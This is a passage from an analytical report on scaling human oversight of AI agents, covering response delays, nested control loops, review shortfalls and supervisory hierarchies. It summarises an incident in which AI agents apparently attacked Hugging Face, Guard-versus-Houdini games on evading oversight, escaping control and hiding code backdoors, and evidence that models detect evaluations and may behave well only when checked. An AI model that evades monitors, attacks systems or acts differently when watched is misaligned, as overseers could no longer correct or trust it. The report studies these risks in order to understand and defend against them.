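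Nobody could have understood the situation in those 14 seconds, or in the five-second pause. People intervened after the market closed, when the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares that had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, took 45 minutes to stop its software. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a faulty order-routing system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the main delay was in understanding the fault. Engineers removed new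 code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

Knight's losses grew roughly in proportion to time, so stopping in half the time would have prevented about half of them. When harm doubles at regular intervals, halving the delay reduces it much more, for example by cutting sixteenfold growth to fourfold.

The response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took days. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had likely carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026). The organisation able to correct the agents therefore learned of its role too late to limit the attack. The delay cannot be divided neatly into steps, because these dates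 do not show when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion.

Courts respond even more slowly. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other alleged attacks, claiming that the company had developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. They argue that legal processes answer questions about agents' conduct slowly and only after the event, and they propose checking legal authority automatically when an agent acts. Their architecture still lacks empirical validation.

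### Fast loops inside slow ones

Some machines are too unstable for anyone to steer directly. Stein (2003) observed that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve processes that diverge too violently for manual control. Åström's slides include the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose deviations grew at a rate *p* of about six per second, doubling every 0.12 seconds. With a human delay *T* of 0.3 seconds, *p* × *T* is 1.8. The X-29's computers therefore made corrections many times a second to keep it stable, and the pilot directed the stabilised aircraft.

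Engineers call this arrangement nested loops. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a typical version with three layers. The top layer makes complex decisions, such as choosing a destination, and runs slowest. The middle layer plans a route. The bottom layer keeps the machine on that route and must be simple because it runs so often. Each layer receives only the information it needs. In an aircraft, the planner sends a path to the layer below and receives back the error in following it.

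The fast loop makes the human's *p* × *T* manageable by changing *p*. If an automatic limit halts the warehouse agent within a minute of a fault, the gap grows by about 1%, and the supervisor can spend four hours on the diagnosis. The fast loop doesn't have to be accurate. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) finds that a quick, imprecise reflex combined with slow, accurate planning can outperform two layers of equal speed and accuracy.

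Trading halts give traders time to work out what is happening when prices move quickly. Under rules that US regulators approved after the flash crash, a share whose price stays at a set limit for 15 seconds stops trading for five minutes. For the largest companies, the limit is usually 5% away from the average price over the previous five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, the whole market normally stops for 15 minutes. Software applies these limits, and exchanges and regulators adjust them over months or years. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges decided after a review to leave it unchanged.

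A halt also stops sound trades, and some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft in flight cannot pause, and a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems, therefore give people different roles according to the speed of the work:

| Work | Role of the human | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead plans and outage scheduling | Decides on every proposal | Hours to days |
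| Rescheduling power plants during the day | Approves at checkpoints | Minutes to hours |
| Voltage control and energy storage | Sets limits and takes over when the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes |
| Deals with outside suppliers | Audits afterwards | The settlement cycle |
| Protection and primary frequency control | No agent in the loop | Milliseconds to seconds |

Conventional automation already handles the decisions in the last row, and Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of them because such equipment must be predictable enough to certify. Elsewhere, they place the human according to how much information a decision needs, how irreversible an error would be and how long people have to react. Rescheduling during the day runs in fifteen-minute cycles, which are too short for a dispatcher to understand and act on every proposal, so she checks only selected stages.

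Zhang and colleagues also recommend regular drills without the agent to test whether staff can take over in the original time, because people lose the skill without anyone noticing. The framework is a proposal, and they note that the few existing prototypes run only on simulators.

A slow human check causes less delay if only the work that depends on it has to wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests using software to trace which of an agent's planned actions depend on one that needs approval, hold those, and let the rest continue. If an agent has ten tasks and two depend on the action awaiting approval, a four-hour wait delays two tasks instead of ten. This also makes removing the check less tempting.

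### When to take back control

After an incident, a supervisor also has to decide how long to stay in charge, because one incident may make another more likely. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. If each incident triggers 0.8 others on average, one original incident leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. In the paper's simulator, checking weakens the triggering, so checking at half the maximum effort would cut the 0.8 to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7.

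Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict later ones. In 78 held-out recordings of coding sessions, containing 52 incidents, a model with incident history predicted the timing of incidents better than one without it, equivalent to giving each incident about 20% more probability on average. Incident history also improved predictions on a larger set of 9,017 decisions by agents on test tasks. But the incident labels were provisional, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Incidents can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, which the models only partly account for.

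The rest of the work is a simulation in which a learned policy chooses how hard to check and how readily to switch between human and AI control. The policy hands control to the human more readily after incidents. During quiet spells, it checks less and hands control back more readily. It scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. Starting from AI control, the human was in control 0.9% of the time when each incident triggered half as many others as in the standard setting, 46.4% in the standard setting, and 73.6% when each triggered one and a half times as many. The human's share was about as sensitive to the fixed cost of human time, falling from 76.0% to 13.7% when that cost rose from 25% below the standard level to 25% above.

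These figures assume that the supervisor sees each incident as it happens. Yan and colleagues leave detection delay for future work, but expect that it would let incidents accumulate and might make sustained supervision more valuable. The *p* × *T* calculation suggests that this omission matters most when each incident triggers more than one other. If each triggers fewer than one, clusters die out on their own, and a late response mainly lengthens them. If each triggers 1.5 others, after an average of an hour, the incident rate grows by a factor of *e* every two hours, and a four-hour delay lets it rise more than sevenfold.

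The policy also controls only how likely a handover is at any moment, so the wait varies. If the average wait is ten minutes, one handover in twenty happens after more than half an hour. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

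## How the shortfall grows with volume and complexity

The five coding agents in the opening section took 900 actions an hour, and one developer could review 13% of them. If her employer adds agents and she works no faster, that share will shrink. How fast it shrinks depends on whether the new agents bring more work, more kinds of work or more connections between agents, because each adds to her task at a different rate.

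### A share that keeps halving

By the throughput condition, reviewers can check a share *C*/(*VL*) of cases properly. Suppose that their time *C* and the time per case *L* stay fixed while the volume *V* doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the share is

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) × 2^(−*t*/*d*).

Reviewers who at first have just enough time to check everything will check half of the work after volume doubles once, a tenth after 3.3 doublings and a hundredth after about 6.6. If the doubling time *d* is four months, that share falls to a tenth in 13 months and a hundredth in 27.

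A single increase in capacity only delays the fall in the share of work reviewed. If volume doubles every *d* months, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by *d* months, and a tool that makes each review ten times faster delays it by about 3.3*d* months. The share stays steady only if capacity doubles as often as volume does. If volume doubles every four months and capacity every twelve, the share halves every six months.

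Missed faults can grow more slowly than unreviewed work. Once reviewers check only a small part of the volume, the number of missed faults is roughly the volume times the fault rate. That number stays level if the AI system's fault rate halves each time its volume doubles.

The four-month doubling time is only illustrative. Published doubling times for AI agents usually describe the length of task an agent can complete, which is a different quantity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reproduces a chart of this growth from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The chart measures a task by how long it takes a human professional. An agent that moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks may hand its supervisor fewer, larger pieces of work. The number of decisions she faces depends on how many agents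 are running, how fast they act and how often they need her.

### What each extra agent adds

Whether agents' variety "grows combinatorially", as Telukunta and colleagues claim, depends on what one counts. Suppose each agent can be in any of eight equally likely states:

| Agents | Possible joint states | Bits, if the agents are independent | Possible pairs | Bits, if all share one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
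| 5 | 32,768 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| 50 | about 10⁴⁵ | 150 | 1,225 | 3 |
| 500 | about 10⁴⁵¹ | 1,500 | 124,750 | 3 |

Each new independent agent multiplies the number of joint states by eight, so the number of states grows exponentially. But each agent adds only three bits of entropy, because a supervisor can ask about each agent separately. Fifty agents take ten times as many questions as five. Telukunta and colleagues state their oversight condition in terms of entropy, which grows linearly with the number of independent agents.

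Interactions make the work grow faster. One agent may rename a column in a database while another writes a query that uses the old name, and neither change looks wrong by itself. A supervisor who checks *n* agents for such conflicts pair by pair has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, a number that roughly quadruples when the number of agents doubles. If the agents double every four months, the share of pairs she can check therefore halves every two months and reaches 1% in about 13 months instead of 27.

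The work of checking every pair of agents for conflicts grows quadratically with the number of agents, but the information the overseer needs grows at most linearly if conflicts depend only on what the agents do. A full account of each agent's actions then determines which pairs conflict, so the entropy of the conflicts cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, which is at most the sum of the agents' individual entropies.

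Conflicts can also involve three or more agents. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and fifty can form about 10¹⁵, so the labour of checking every group grows combinatorially. Telukunta and colleagues include a term for groups of three or more in their formula for collective risk but do not estimate it.

Few real systems come near these totals, because most agents have no link to most others. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely built systems of connected agents. Agents interacted mainly through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Some customer-service systems pass each query from a routing agent to one specialist, and a chain of *n* agents has only *n* − 1 links. A codebase that every agent can edit, however, could link them all.

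Shared causes have the opposite effect, as with the warehouses that used one forecast. Suppose each of 100 agents is faulty one time in twenty. If the faults are independent, their entropy is about 29 bits. If a single flaw in a common model causes all of them, the entropy is 0.29 bits. Many possible conflicts may likewise result from one misread instruction. The supervisor then needs less information to identify the faults, but finding them late can do more harm, because the common flaw makes all 100 agents fail together one time in twenty, whereas independent faults affect about five agents at any time.

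Real agents fall between these extremes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Telukunta and colleagues point out that a company that automates agent deployment also needs more oversight, and they recommend funding the two together. For independent agents, the tools that multiply a supervisor's capacity must double in power each time the number of agents doubles. Agents that interact require more than that, but the paper cannot show how much more because it does not measure how strongly real agents interact.

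### Complexity as a cost in quality

How much harm a shrinking share does depends on the quality of the work that nobody reviews. Carlos Azevedo's preprint *Minimal Oversight* has a simple formula for this. If agents get a fraction σ of their outputs right, and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the errors in the share *s* that she reviews, the delivered quality is

σ + (1 − σ)*cs*.

If the agents get 55% of outputs right (σ = 0.55) and the supervisor catches 65% of the errors she reviews (*c* = 0.65), she has to review at least 85% of outputs to deliver a quality of 0.80. Under the growth law with *d* at four months, the share she can review falls from 100% to below 85% within the first month. If the agents get 75% right, she needs to review only 31%, and her share takes nearly seven months to fall that far. As the reviewed share *s* approaches zero, quality falls to σ, the level the agents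 reach without her. The formula assumes a constant catch rate, but a reviewer who tires or hurries would catch fewer errors, so quality would fall sooner.

Azevedo also asks what happens when the work becomes less predictable. He defines the *process entropy* of a workflow as the total uncertainty, in bits, about the route a task takes, the tools the agents call and the timing of their steps. An agent that picks one of four tools at random adds two bits, while a fixed sequence adds none. Near a given way of working, he argues, quality is at least

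*C* − λ*H*,

where *H* is the process entropy, *C* the best quality the system can reach without that uncertainty, and λ the quality lost per bit. If *C* is 0.80, λ is 0.02 and the lowest acceptable quality is 0.50, the workflow can have 15 bits. That is fifteen yes/no choices, or about 33,000 equally likely routes. Doubling the number of routes costs only 0.02 in quality, so this law too penalises bits instead of states.

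The gap between expected and acceptable quality is a buffer, and drift uses it up. Drift here means a steady decline in quality, for example because the incoming tasks change. Dividing the buffer by the rate of drift gives the *autonomy time*, the average time the system can run before someone has to intervene. It plays the same part as neglect time in the fan-out formula. Azevedo works it out for a reconstructed software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items:

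| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Best achievable quality | 0.86 |
| Lowest acceptable quality | 0.75 |
| Loss from 2.3 bits of process entropy | 0.046 |
| Remaining buffer | 0.064 |
| Drift per unit of time | 0.012 |
| Autonomy time | 5.3 units |

Adding one yes/no choice to this workflow would cut the autonomy time from 5.3 units to 3.7, and adding three would leave almost none. The preprint does not define the unit in hours or days.

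The linear law is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. It assumes that the agents' choices are independent and that each output is either right or wrong. Azevedo calls it a local approximation, and the derivation combines several unknown factors into λ. The derivation also converts a bound on information into a bound on quality without adjusting the coefficient. Even if the law holds, it gives only a lower bound on quality. A workflow with more than 15 bits is no longer guaranteed to meet the target but may still meet it, so Azevedo goes too far in saying that no policy could.

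The formula for autonomy time applies only when quality drifts steadily, not when it only fluctuates at random. A supervisor would also have to measure drift before anyone corrects the output, because a reviewer who checks everything and catches 70% of errors hides 70% of any decline. In Azevedo's simulations, which were built from the same assumptions as the formulas, the autonomy time varied with drift as he predicted, but the formula's values were about 20% too high.

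### Supervision that falls behind and stays behind

In Azevedo's model quality declines smoothly. Li and Lu think that supervision can instead give way suddenly, because supervisors who fall behind become worse at supervising. They count the bits of behaviour that supervisors can tell apart. Call this number *R*. In simplified form, their equation is

d*R*/d*t* = *I* − (μ + γ)*R*.

Training and tools add *I* bits a month. Ordinary decay removes a fraction μ, as staff leave, standards age and developers update the AI system. The extra decay γ applies only while *R* is smaller than the variety of the system's behaviour.

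Suppose, with invented figures, that the system's behaviour has ten bits of variety, *I* is 1.2 and μ is 0.1. *R* then settles at 12, which is above ten. If the organisation cuts its spending on supervision by a quarter, *I* becomes 0.9, and *R* falls towards 9, dropping below ten after about eleven months. If γ is also 0.1 and starts acting at that moment, *R* falls towards 4.5. Restoring the old budget brings it back only to 6. To get *R* above ten again, the organisation has to raise *I* above 2.0, although any value above 1.0 would have kept *R* above ten in the first place. Engineers call this dependence on past states hysteresis.

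The same equation gives the cost of staying ahead. In this example, if the AI system is fully capable, *I* must exceed μ log₂(1 + *M*), where *M* is the size of the task space. This threshold is 1.0 for 1,023 tasks, 1.1 for 2,047 and 2.0 for about a million, so a thousandfold increase in scope only doubles it. Li and Lu conclude that an organisation limits its supervision costs mainly by choosing what a system may work on, since greater capability cannot raise the required *I* above the threshold for a given task space.

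This slow growth is consistent with the growth law because the two concern different quantities. *R* measures how many kinds of behaviour supervisors could recognise if they looked. It excludes the work of looking, which rises with every action the system takes.

The logarithm also depends on each unit of spending yielding a constant number of bits. Li and Lu acknowledge in an appendix that studies of real audits find that cost rises as a power of scope, with an exponent between 0 and 1. If cost rose with the square root of scope, a thousandfold increase in scope would multiply cost by about 32. They also leave open whether AI tools might make supervisors more productive as the systems improve, which would slow or prevent the shortfall.

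The sudden collapse depends on γ. If the extra decay is weak, or sets in very gradually, *R* declines smoothly and recovers when the budget recovers. In the example, if the switch is spread over about one bit, no level of spending can produce a collapse unless γ exceeds roughly 0.05 a month. Nobody has measured γ. As support, Li and Lu cite a study in which training a language model on a narrow task made it misbehave in unrelated ways, but that study is about AI models, not the people supervising them.

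Li and Lu have more direct evidence about reviewers from two randomised trials of journal peer review, in which a single reviewer found between 21% and 30% of errors. At that rate, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers to miss fewer than 5%. Li and Lu also examined 60 merged changes in each of four large open-source projects, including Kubernetes and PyTorch, and counted an average of 1.3 reviewers per change. They calculate that review there falls short by a factor of 4.5 to 9.8. Yet these projects release widely used software, so either tests and users catch much of what reviewers miss, or detection rates for journal articles are a poor guide to code review. Li and Lu say they have not verified any of their claims on a real system.

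### A company whose output tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

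Because the company also had more developers, total volume grew 3.1-fold, doubling about every eight months. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

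The growth law closely fits the row for the commented share. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, that share would have fallen from 39% to 39% × 1.5/3.1, or about 19%. The actual figure was about 21%. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Those extra approvals kept the human-reviewed share as high as 68%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same number of reviews had to cover more code.

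At those rates, the commented share would halve about every thirteen months and take nearly five more years to reach 1%. That is much slower than in the four-month example. He and colleagues consider the company they studied unusually favourable to AI, and its developers could use the tools without limits.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

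These results are partial evidence against Li and Lu's collapse. Human scrutiny per change roughly halved, yet reviewers kept commenting at the same rate, with no sign that falling behind made them less active. But AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught what people no longer looked for. He et al. warn that their measures are coarse and miss outages, defects that nobody reverts, and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers less than a year after the mandate, which is little time for reviewers' knowledge of the code to decay, and counting comments would not detect that decay anyway.

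*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, which produced more code while receiving fewer human review comments per line. Code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents received far fewer comments per line.

The companies that build the most capable models may be further along. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. A model leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They also quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describing a stage the company is approaching, in which "hundreds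 to thousands of agents run" and people step in only for exceptions.

A thousand agents working at the pace of the developer's five would take 180,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each action could read 120 an hour, so reading them all would take 1,500 reviewers, more than one per agent.

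## Supervising through layers: what hierarchies gain and lose

No manager could direct 1,500 reviewers alone, so organisations of that size add layers of supervision. If each supervisor oversees *s* subordinates, the person at the top reaches *s*ⁿ agents through *n* layers. With a span of control of ten, one layer reaches ten agents, two reach 100 and three reach 1,000.

Three layers of supervision over a thousand agents need 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 supervisors, or about one for every nine agents, and this ratio hardly changes as the organisation grows. But layers do not reduce the number of actions to be read. If all 111 supervisors spent thirty seconds on each action, they could read 13,320 of the agents' 180,000 actions an hour, or about 7%. To read everything, the organisation would still need the 1,500 reviewers, plus 167 managers to oversee them in groups of ten. Layers reduce how much the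 person at the top must attend to, but she no longer deals with the agents directly.

### What gets lost on the way down

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He drew on Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

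If every layer passes on the same fraction, *a*ⁿ of the original intention survives *n* layers. With three layers, 73% survives when *a* is 0.9, but only 34% when *a* is 0.7. The rest is control loss. (Williamson counts the levels of an organisation, including the top one, so his exponent is one less than his number of levels.)

Control loss limits size because costs grow faster than useful work. Adding a layer multiplies the number of agents by *s* but the useful work by only *a* × *s*. Suppose an agent's work is worth 1 if it fully serves the top person's intentions, and each agent costs 0.4 to run, including its share of supervision. With a span of ten and *a* at 0.9, total profit peaks at eight layers, or 100 million agents. With *a* at 0.7, it peaks at two layers, or 100 agents.

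A single fraction is a crude measure of oversight, since the missing 27% could be matters of style or could include the rule against deleting customer data. Managers can partly avoid the chain of retelling by sending one written instruction to a thousand agents at once, so that information is lost only through each agent's own misreading. But no instruction covers every case, so layers in between still have to interpret it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter. In a chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding can be passed down without any agent questioning it. They recommend building agents that stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous.

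Losses can also build up over time within a single link. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) simulates an honest superior and an honest subordinate who misunderstand each other slightly in every exchange. What the superior learns in one round determines how good her questions and orders are in the next. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. The other two collapsed when run for longer.

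van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. However, their first version of the model did not collapse. In that version, the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. The collapse appeared when they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. Bartlett's work suggests that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, but it does not supply that number.

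### Wider spans, thinner attention

An organisation can avoid extra layers by widening its spans, but then each supervisor gives less time to each subordinate. In one version of his model, Williamson assumed that *a* = exp(−*ks*²), where *k* is a constant. If *k* is set so that a span of ten gives *a* = 0.9, there are several ways to reach about a thousand agents:

| Span | Layers | Supervisors | Intent surviving each layer | Intent reaching the agents |
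|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 34% | 12% |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 5 | 341 | 98% | 92% |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 99.6% | 96% |

Under this formula, narrow spans give better control despite the extra layers, but with a span of two the organisation needs as many supervisors as agents. The result depends on how quickly control falls as the span widens. If the loss at each layer grew in proportion to the span instead of its square, the best span for control alone would be *e*, or about 2.7, and the cost of supervisors would push it higher. Goubko and Mishin report in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that the economist Yingyi Qian proved the best span in his model always exceeds *e*. They put the span in most real organisations at four to ten.

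Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain control loss instead of assuming it. Their supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, who may slack when nobody checks. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, used a simpler version of this idea. A supervisor with a span of *s* checks each employee with probability 1/*s*, and an employee caught slacking loses the whole wage *w*. If effort costs the employee *v*, working is worth *w* − *v* and slacking is worth (1 − 1/*s*)*w*. The employee works only if *w* is at least *s* × *v*, so doubling the span doubles the minimum wage needed to prevent slacking.

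Calvo and Wellisz found that this kind of control loss need not limit an organisation's size. Supervisors can slack too, but if the owner gives them the same pay and the same chance of being checked as workers, they work just as hard. She can repeat this arrangement at every layer, and profit grows without limit as long as one layer of supervision earns her more than doing the work herself.

The result requires checks that employees cannot predict. If they know when someone is watching, they work only then, so keeping a hundred people busy for half the week takes fifty person-weeks of supervision. The supervisors need watching too, so the owner has to supply all fifty weeks herself, and adding layers does not let her supervise more people.

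Researchers disagree about whether the result holds. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, reports that it still holds when several assumptions are made more realistic, whereas van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 1981 article that they say refutes it mathematically. Reviewers also disagree about Qian's model, in which a lapse at any layer reduces the value of all the work below it. Mookherjee concludes that firm size is limited in this model, while Goubko and Mishin conclude that it is not.

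AI agents do not work for wages, so the pay formula does not apply to them, but their supervisors still need surprise checks. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that frontier language models can detect when someone is evaluating them. If an agent behaved well only when it recognised a check, its supervisor would be like an owner whose employees know the inspection timetable.

### Passing up only the exceptions

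In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano offered a different reason for layers: they let an organisation use scarce knowledge sparingly. In his model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. She sends whatever she cannot solve to the manager above her. Each question takes a manager's time, whether or not she can answer it.

Suppose each agent takes 180 actions an hour and refers 2% of them, or 3.6 an hour, to a supervisor. If she spends thirty seconds on each referral, she can answer 120 an hour and cover 33 agents. If she passes on a tenth of them, a second-layer supervisor working at the same pace can cover ten first-layer supervisors, and through them 333 agents. If the agents learned to settle half of the cases they now refer, each supervisor could cover twice as many agents.

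In Garicano's model, workers always know when they can't solve a problem. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize it, and would then never pass the problem up to a supervisor. The example also ignores queues, and accounting for them would lower these spans.

Every layer also takes time. Roy Radner, another economist, modeled this in 1993 as an office that has to combine many pieces of information, such as a column of figures. Suppose the office has 1,000 reports, and adding a report or a colleague's subtotal to a running total takes one minute. One person needs 1,000 minutes. If 100 people divide the reports, each adds up ten in ten minutes, and combining their subtotals in pairs takes seven more one-minute rounds, for a total of 17 minutes. With 500 people the total is 11 minutes, and adding more people can't shorten it further because the subtotals still have to be combined.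 In general, the shortest possible time grows with the logarithm of the number of reports.

The time messages take to pass through a hierarchy adds to a supervisor's response delay. Suppose a message takes half an hour to pass each layer in either direction. If a fault must be reported up three layers and the decision sent back down, the response takes three hours, and a fault that doubles every hour grows eightfold. A first-line supervisor with the authority to act would have stopped it after an hour, when it had doubled.

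### Local control and the limits of summaries

Information theory gives another reason to act low down. Let X be what an agent actually did, Y a first-line supervisor's report on it, and Z a manager's summary of that report. If the manager sees only the report, then

*I*(X;Z) ≤ *I*(X;Y).

This is the *data-processing inequality*. The proof writes the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

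*I*(X;Y) + *I*(X;Z|Y) = *I*(X;Z) + *I*(X;Y|Z).

Once Y is known, Z gives no further information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows.

The careful reviewer from the opening section misjudges one action in ten, so each verdict carries about 0.12 bits of information. If a manager passes the verdicts on but reverses one in ten, each carries about 0.065 bits, and a second such manager reduces this to about 0.04. A manager who made no errors would preserve the 0.12 bits, but could add to it only by looking at some of the agents' work herself.

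A summary can still help a manager, because the inequality concerns how much information a report contains, not how easily someone can use it. In the same way, the list of current permissions helped the language models that Guo and Guo tested.

A hierarchy gains most when lower layers correct faults instead of only reporting them. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 5% chance of a fault in any hour. Identifying the faulty agents then takes about 286 bits an hour. If a hundred first-line supervisors oversee ten agents each, each supervisor handles about 2.9 bits. If they correct 95% of the faults, about 25 bits an hour remain for the ten supervisors above them, and if those correct 95% of the rest, fewer than two bits an hour reach the top. Nobody handles more than about three bits an hour, though supervisors still have to read all of the agents' output to find the faults.

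Ashby devoted the last chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to amplifying regulation. His law rules out any regulator that removes more variety than it has, but a person can use her small capacity to choose or design a larger regulator. If she chooses one of 1,024 possible rulebooks for the first-line supervisors, she makes a single ten-bit choice, and their decisions can then remove hundreds of bits of variety every hour. The supervisors handle the information about faults, so none of it passes through her.

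Stafford Beer built his *viable system model* on this idea, beginning with *Brain of the Firm* (1972). Any organisation that can survive on its own, he argued, needs five functions:

| Function | Task | A possible version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Does the work in units that regulate themselves | Teams of agents with their own tests and limits |
| System 2 | Stops the units from disrupting one another | File locks and shared schedules |
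| System 3 | Allocates resources and holds units to account | A supervisor who sets budgets and permissions |
| System 4 | Watches the outside world and the future | Staff who track new models and new threats |
| System 5 | Sets the organisation's purpose and policy | The owners or the board |

Each unit in System 1 contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so the pattern repeats at every layer. Beer also added two channels that bypass the ordinary reports. One lets System 3 inspect the work directly from time to time. This avoids the limit set by the data-processing inequality because the inspector does not depend on the unit's own account. The other channel carries urgent alarms straight to the top. The model is for diagnosing organisations and does not predict how many agents a given structure can control.

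### AI systems in the middle layers

People could not staff these layers fast enough to keep up with AI agents, so researchers have proposed using AI systems instead. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

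They had language models play games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade oversight. They rated each model in each role with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. A Guard with a score of *E*(G) beats a Houdini with *E*(H) with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(H) − *E*(G))/400)),

so a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then fitted lines to show how each score rises with a model's general ability, which they took from the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

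| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The Debate figure can't be compared directly with the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a Guard that acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

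Engels and colleagues estimate the best number of steps between the first Guard and the final Houdini by multiplying the steps' probabilities of success, because every step has to succeed. Whether extra steps help depends on which side the game favours. If it favours neither side at equal ability, and both gain a game point for each point of ability, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If the Guard has a 400-point head start, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three 56%.

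Engels and colleagues therefore advise choosing forms of oversight in which Guards start ahead and gain more from added ability. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Backdoor Code was worrying because stronger Houdinis won more often while stronger Guards improved little. However, the stronger Houdinis won more because they were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better.

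The models played only single steps, and the figures for chains come from the fitted lines. The Houdinis had been prompted to deceive, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and in Wargames another language model decided who had won. All the models date from early 2025 or before. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the safety of any real chain, though multiplying across steps would be valid for a chain whose steps were independent.

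The risk of failure also accumulates. If an organisation repeats the whole process for each new generation of models, and any failure is permanent, a 10% risk each time gives it an even chance of losing control within about seven generations. At a 1% risk, reaching an even chance takes about 69 generations.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, objects that adding AI systems as supervisors never ends the regress. It argues that certifying a system at each stage does not certify that it will stay safe as it changes. This argument rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show how often a particular chain of supervisors would fail.

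### Corrected work hides the worker

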